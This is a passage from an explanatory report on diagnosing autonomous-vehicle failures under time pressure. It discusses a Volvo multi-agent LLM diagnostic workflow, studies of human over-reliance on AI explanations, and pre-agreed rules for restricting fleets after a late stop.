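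The assessor should agree with the company in advance how to treat stops with two sufficient causes, because the car will still stop if only one cause is removed, even when the explanation is right. The assessor also has to choose the stops from a complete list that the company has had no chance to shorten. This sample will still cover only stops that happened, so the assessor needs to search separately for cases in which the car should have braked but didn't.

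## Using explanations when time is short

Companies often have to act on a failure before anyone knows its cause. If a car stops late for a woman at dusk, the company must decide that evening whether its other cars keep driving, although its engineers may need weeks to find out why the software was late to add her to its object list.

### Three deadlines

| Deadline | Decision due | What an engineer can examine in time | What can wait |
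|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped vehicle or fleet | Whether to restart the vehicle, and whether the others keep driving | The recording around the failure, and which vehicles run the same software | The faulty line of code or the gap in the training data |
| A release date | Whether to release the new version, hold it back or restrict where it drives | How the old and new versions handle the failed scene and similar ones | Why the new version fails, if the old one can stay in service |
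| A report to a regulator | Whether the rules require a report, and which facts to give | Time, place, injuries, software version and whether the system was driving | The cause, which the company can describe as unknown for now |

A stopped mining truck interrupts production, so there is pressure to restart it. After the late stop, by contrast, the danger comes from the cars still driving. Suppose, as before, that a pedestrian in dark clothing steps out at dusk once in every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would meet about seven such pedestrians a day. The company can reduce the danger that same evening by slowing its cars at dusk, even if nobody knows yet which part of the software was at fault.

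Before a release, engineers can run the failed scene on both the current and new versions. If the current version passes and the new one fails, they have enough reason to hold the new one back. If both fail, holding back the release does not protect anyone from this fault, and the company has to decide whether to restrict the cars already on the road.

A first report to a regulator mainly describes what happened. Since manufacturers in the EU must report serious crashes without delay, they may have to file before they know the cause. A company that names a cause in its first report may find it harder to abandon that theory later.

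### From a timeline to a full analysis

The sequence below is a synthesis of research on driving systems, cloud services and human judgment. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. In the first minutes, build a short timeline from the recording. It should contain the last normal moment, the first sign of trouble and the state of each part of the system at both. Use it to decide whether to stop or restrict the vehicles.
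2. In the next hour or so, list at least two possible causes, with the evidence against each and the quickest test that would tell them apart. Use the list to decide which team investigates and which recordings to save.
3. Over the following days or weeks, replay the scene with one thing changed at a time, as ROCAS does in a simulator. Use the results to choose a repair, lift the restriction and update the safety case.

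In the dusk case, the timeline might show the 0.9-second gap before the woman entered the object list. The company can act on the timeline alone, because it would slow its cars at dusk whatever caused the gap.

### The Volvo study

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a November 2026 study by Seegers and colleagues with Volvo Autonomous Solutions, provides evidence on the timeline and the list of causes. When one of Volvo's driverless mining trucks fails, somebody files a ticket that may contain little more than a note that the truck stopped unexpectedly, sometimes with a guess at the cause. The recording can be several gigabytes, far too large to give to a language model directly.

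The researchers built a workflow with four stages:

1. A language model separates what the reporter saw from what the reporter thinks caused it.
2. Ordinary programs search the recording for the last normal moment, the first error, and unusual signals and messages. A language model condenses the results into a timeline and a snapshot of all subsystems.
3. Up to five AI analysts look for causes, each in a separate session of the same model. One builds a fault tree, one tries out alternative explanations, one traces the code and one checks recent code changes. The fifth assesses the reporter's theory and must look for evidence against it as well as for it. The other four never see the theory.
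4. A coordinating AI agent merges explanations that describe the same fault, helped by a program that suggests likely matches, and another session of the model rates them. An explanation ranks higher if several analysts reached it independently.

The researchers hid the theory because AI agents tend to stick with an early idea. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) analysed 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud failures. Fixing on one explanation and failing to revise it when new evidence contradicted it were among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis.

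One of Volvo's incidents shows the danger. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeat runs it drove onto the ramp. The reporter had noticed that the truck briefly went too fast and blamed the speed control. But the software searched for undrivable terrain only below a certain speed, so the brief excess switched the search off and the truck failed to detect the edge. A single AI agent that read the whole ticket blamed the speed control in all three of its explanations. In the workflow, only one analyst found the real fault. Its input included the excess speed but not the reporter's theory, and the workflow ranked its explanation third.

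Discarding the theory would also have been a mistake. In another incident, only the analyst that had read the reporter's theory found an explanation that got full marks from both of the study's human experts.

The researchers tested the workflow on 12 solved incidents, using the code as it stood just before each fix. For comparison, they gave a single agent the same model, tools and code.

| Located by one of the top three explanations | Workflow | Single agent |
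|---|---|---|
| Faulty module (of 12) | 11 | 9 |
| Faulty file (of 12) | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty function (of 12) | 6 | 4 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Twelve incidents are too few to show that the workflow is better. The two systems differed on the faulty file in only four incidents. The workflow alone found it in three of them, and the single agent alone in one. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the workflow would occur 31 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the workflow's success rate is 52 to 98 per cent, but this assumes a random sample, and the researchers picked the incidents for variety. The difference in cost is much clearer, since the workflow cost at least five times as much in every incident. Both amounts are small compared with an engineer's pay for the same work.

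### Why the experts disagreed

An explanation can identify the right file and still be wrong. Two engineers from the team that develops the trucks' driving software compared each explanation with the known fix and rated it from 1 to 5. They accepted explanations rated 4 or higher, meaning that someone who followed the explanation would make the repair in the right place. One of them accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents. The other did so in only four, all among those nine.

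A test of the trucks' rollover protection illustrates the gap. The software stopped a truck that was tipping out its load with its trailer tilted. After a remote restart, the truck finished unloading at the same tilt because the restarted safety check reported a safe angle until a timer ran out. The workflow's top explanation described this and named the right function. One expert rated it 4 and the other rated it 3.

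The experts at least knew the answer, but an engineer on call doesn't. The workflow's own scores wouldn't help the engineer much either, because they had almost no correlation (0.02) with the experts' ratings across all 36 explanations. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is probably right.

The experts agreed more about the timelines. In eight incidents, both thought the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area, and in two of these neither had accepted any explanation. Neither called any timeline misleading. The experts already knew the fix, which may have made the relevant entries easier to spot, so the timelines could be less useful in a live investigation. But the result is a good reason to give engineers the timeline separately, before any list of causes.

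The study did not measure engineers' time. The experts rated finished results for old incidents, and Seegers and colleagues say that only live investigations can show whether the workflow helps engineers find a cause faster.

Some cloud companies have published how long it takes to find the cause of a problem. *KRCA* (2026) reports that engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, needed about 52 minutes on average before the company introduced the AI tool the paper describes. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool at Meta, which produced its first useful explanation after a median of 7 minutes and its final one after about 15. The tool found the exact cause in 45 per cent of the scored cases and a useful direction in 60 per cent.

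When Meta's engineers used the tool, incidents took about 52 per cent less time to mitigate after detection. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so those incidents may have been easier to resolve for other reasons. Cloud engineers can also query a running system and compare thousands of past outages, while a truck leaves a single recording, so diagnosing a problem with a truck may well take longer.

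### Recognising the right answer

An engineer with a ranked list still has to recognise the right entry. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave students a list of program lines ranked by how likely each was to be faulty. The 34 participants had 30 minutes for each of two bugs, one in a Tetris game and one in a program that reads data files.

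In the main experiment, 24 students used the list for one bug and ordinary tools for the other. On the Tetris bug, they took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On the harder bug, they took 20 minutes 16 seconds with the list and 22 minutes 30 seconds without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The list made the strongest students much faster at the Tetris bug, but the researchers picked out this group after seeing the results. In a follow-up with the other ten students, moving the faulty line of the harder bug from 83rd place to 16th brought no improvement.

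The list may have helped so little because students often didn't recognize the faulty lines when they saw them. The logs show that ten students in the main experiment clicked on a faulty line, but only one stopped searching there. The others kept using the list for another ten minutes on average. Most participants said the list was mainly useful for pointing them in the right direction, much as Volvo's experts found with the timelines. The experiment used two small programs and student participants, so it can't show how much a list would help professionals, particularly a list with explanations.

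People can also accept a bad explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists used SHAP or another explanation tool on a model that predicted income. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. Participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

For one problem, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced an odd spike in the graph. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

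Kaur and colleagues surveyed another 197 data scientists and showed about half of them graphs with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct graphs, but they were about as willing to deploy it.

### What time pressure changes

Research on explanations under time pressure comes mostly from outside engineering. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate and explanations. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in DNA testing.

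| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgments reversed after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed judgments | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = copied) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI reduced the average error, and the experts relied on it more when a countdown limited their time. Wrong advice did not mislead them more often under the countdown, but the resulting errors were larger. With only 19 widely varying cases in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less.

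The study can't show what the explanations contributed, because all the AI advice came with them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions with and without explanations. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, mostly when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate overall.

Taking longer may not solve the problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose spent longer on their decisions but still tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), Huang, Mustafin and colleagues gave 25 programmers two hours to fix nine bugs, with a program that checked every fix mathematically. The ten who could ask an AI model fixed fewer bugs than the 15 who couldn't. Some of the ten spent far too long trying one wrong suggestion after another, even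 though the checker kept rejecting them. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is much weaker than current ones, so this would probably happen less often with a newer model.

### When a quick answer is worth checking

Suppose an engineer with only the timeline needs 120 minutes to find the faulty module. Checking three suggested causes takes *c* minutes, and the right one is among them with probability *p*. If none is right, the engineer has to do the full search afterwards, so the average time is

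*c* + (1 − *p*) × 120

This is less than 120 minutes if *c* is less than 120*p*. The stricter Volvo expert's count gives a *p* of 4/12, so the checks save time only if they take less than 40 minutes. The other expert's count gives a *p* of 9/12, which raises the limit to 90 minutes. An hour of checking would therefore save time by the second count but lose time by the stricter one.

The formula assumes that the engineer recognises the right cause and rejects the wrong ones. The students in Parnin and Orso's study often missed the right answer, and the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study often accepted a wrong one. A wrong diagnosis can do much more harm than the delay from checking it. If the company blames a dirty camera for the late stop and lifts the speed limit, its cars will still have the software fault when they meet another seven pedestrians in dark clothing every day.

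Two habits make this mistake more likely. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information received, and premature closure means ending the search as soon as one explanation seems to fit. A company can reduce both without losing much time:

- The engineer reads the timeline and writes down possible causes before opening the tool's list. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) suggests that this order encourages people to form their own view. It also found that people rarely read an explanation closely when the AI agrees with them, so agreement with the tool shouldn't end the search.
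- A colleague who hasn't heard the leading theory reads the same timeline, like the Volvo analysts that never saw the reporter's guess.
- Nobody closes the case with fewer than two plausible causes on the list, or before running a test that could have ruled out the leading one.

Software can enforce part of this. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool for cloud services that rejects an AI model's report until it contains minimum evidence. For many alerts, the report must include the state of the failed component and at least one other signal that confirms the problem. The model must write "Unknown" if it lacks a value. The tool named the right cause in all ten staged failures. Six on-call engineers trusted its diagnoses but doubted the fixes it recommended. Their caution would also make sense for vehicles, where a quick diagnosis can direct the search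 but a repair needs the full analysis.

### Preparing before a failure

Engineers need recorded signals to build a timeline, so the recording should cover every subsystem and start well before the event. Ticket forms can have one box for what the reporter saw and another for what they think caused it, so nobody has to separate the two later.

The vehicle's software can trigger the summary automatically, so a timeline is ready when the engineer opens the ticket. In an earlier version of the Volvo workflow, each AI analyst searched the recording separately, at a median cost of about $21 per incident. Extracting the evidence once, mostly with ordinary programs, reduced this to $8.69. The analysts also received a list of harmless warnings so they wouldn't mistake routine messages for symptoms.

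Volvo's automatic summary programs search for unusual values, so they can overlook a missing message or a value within its normal range. In the late stop, an object list without the pedestrian would look normal, so the timeline might begin with the late brake command and leave out the 0.9 seconds before it. For any late stop, the engineer should also check the camera images and note when the pedestrian first becomes visible.

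A company can also decide in advance when to restrict its vehicles, so that nobody has to argue about it on the night. An illustrative rule for the late stop could be:

*If a car starts braking more than half a second late for a pedestrian, every car with the same software drives at no more than 25 kilometres an hour in similar light until engineers have ruled out a shared fault.*

The rule depends only on the car's behaviour and the conditions, both of which the engineer can read from the timeline. Lifting the restriction should require stronger evidence than imposing it, such as 300 varied simulated encounters without a late stop. If the on-call engineer can't name the faulty module within the required 60 minutes, the restriction stays in place.

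A rule that triggers too easily would slow the fleet every week, and staff would soon look for ways around it. Before adopting the rule, the company can apply it to a year of old recordings and count how often it would have slowed the fleet and how many of those events involved a real fault.
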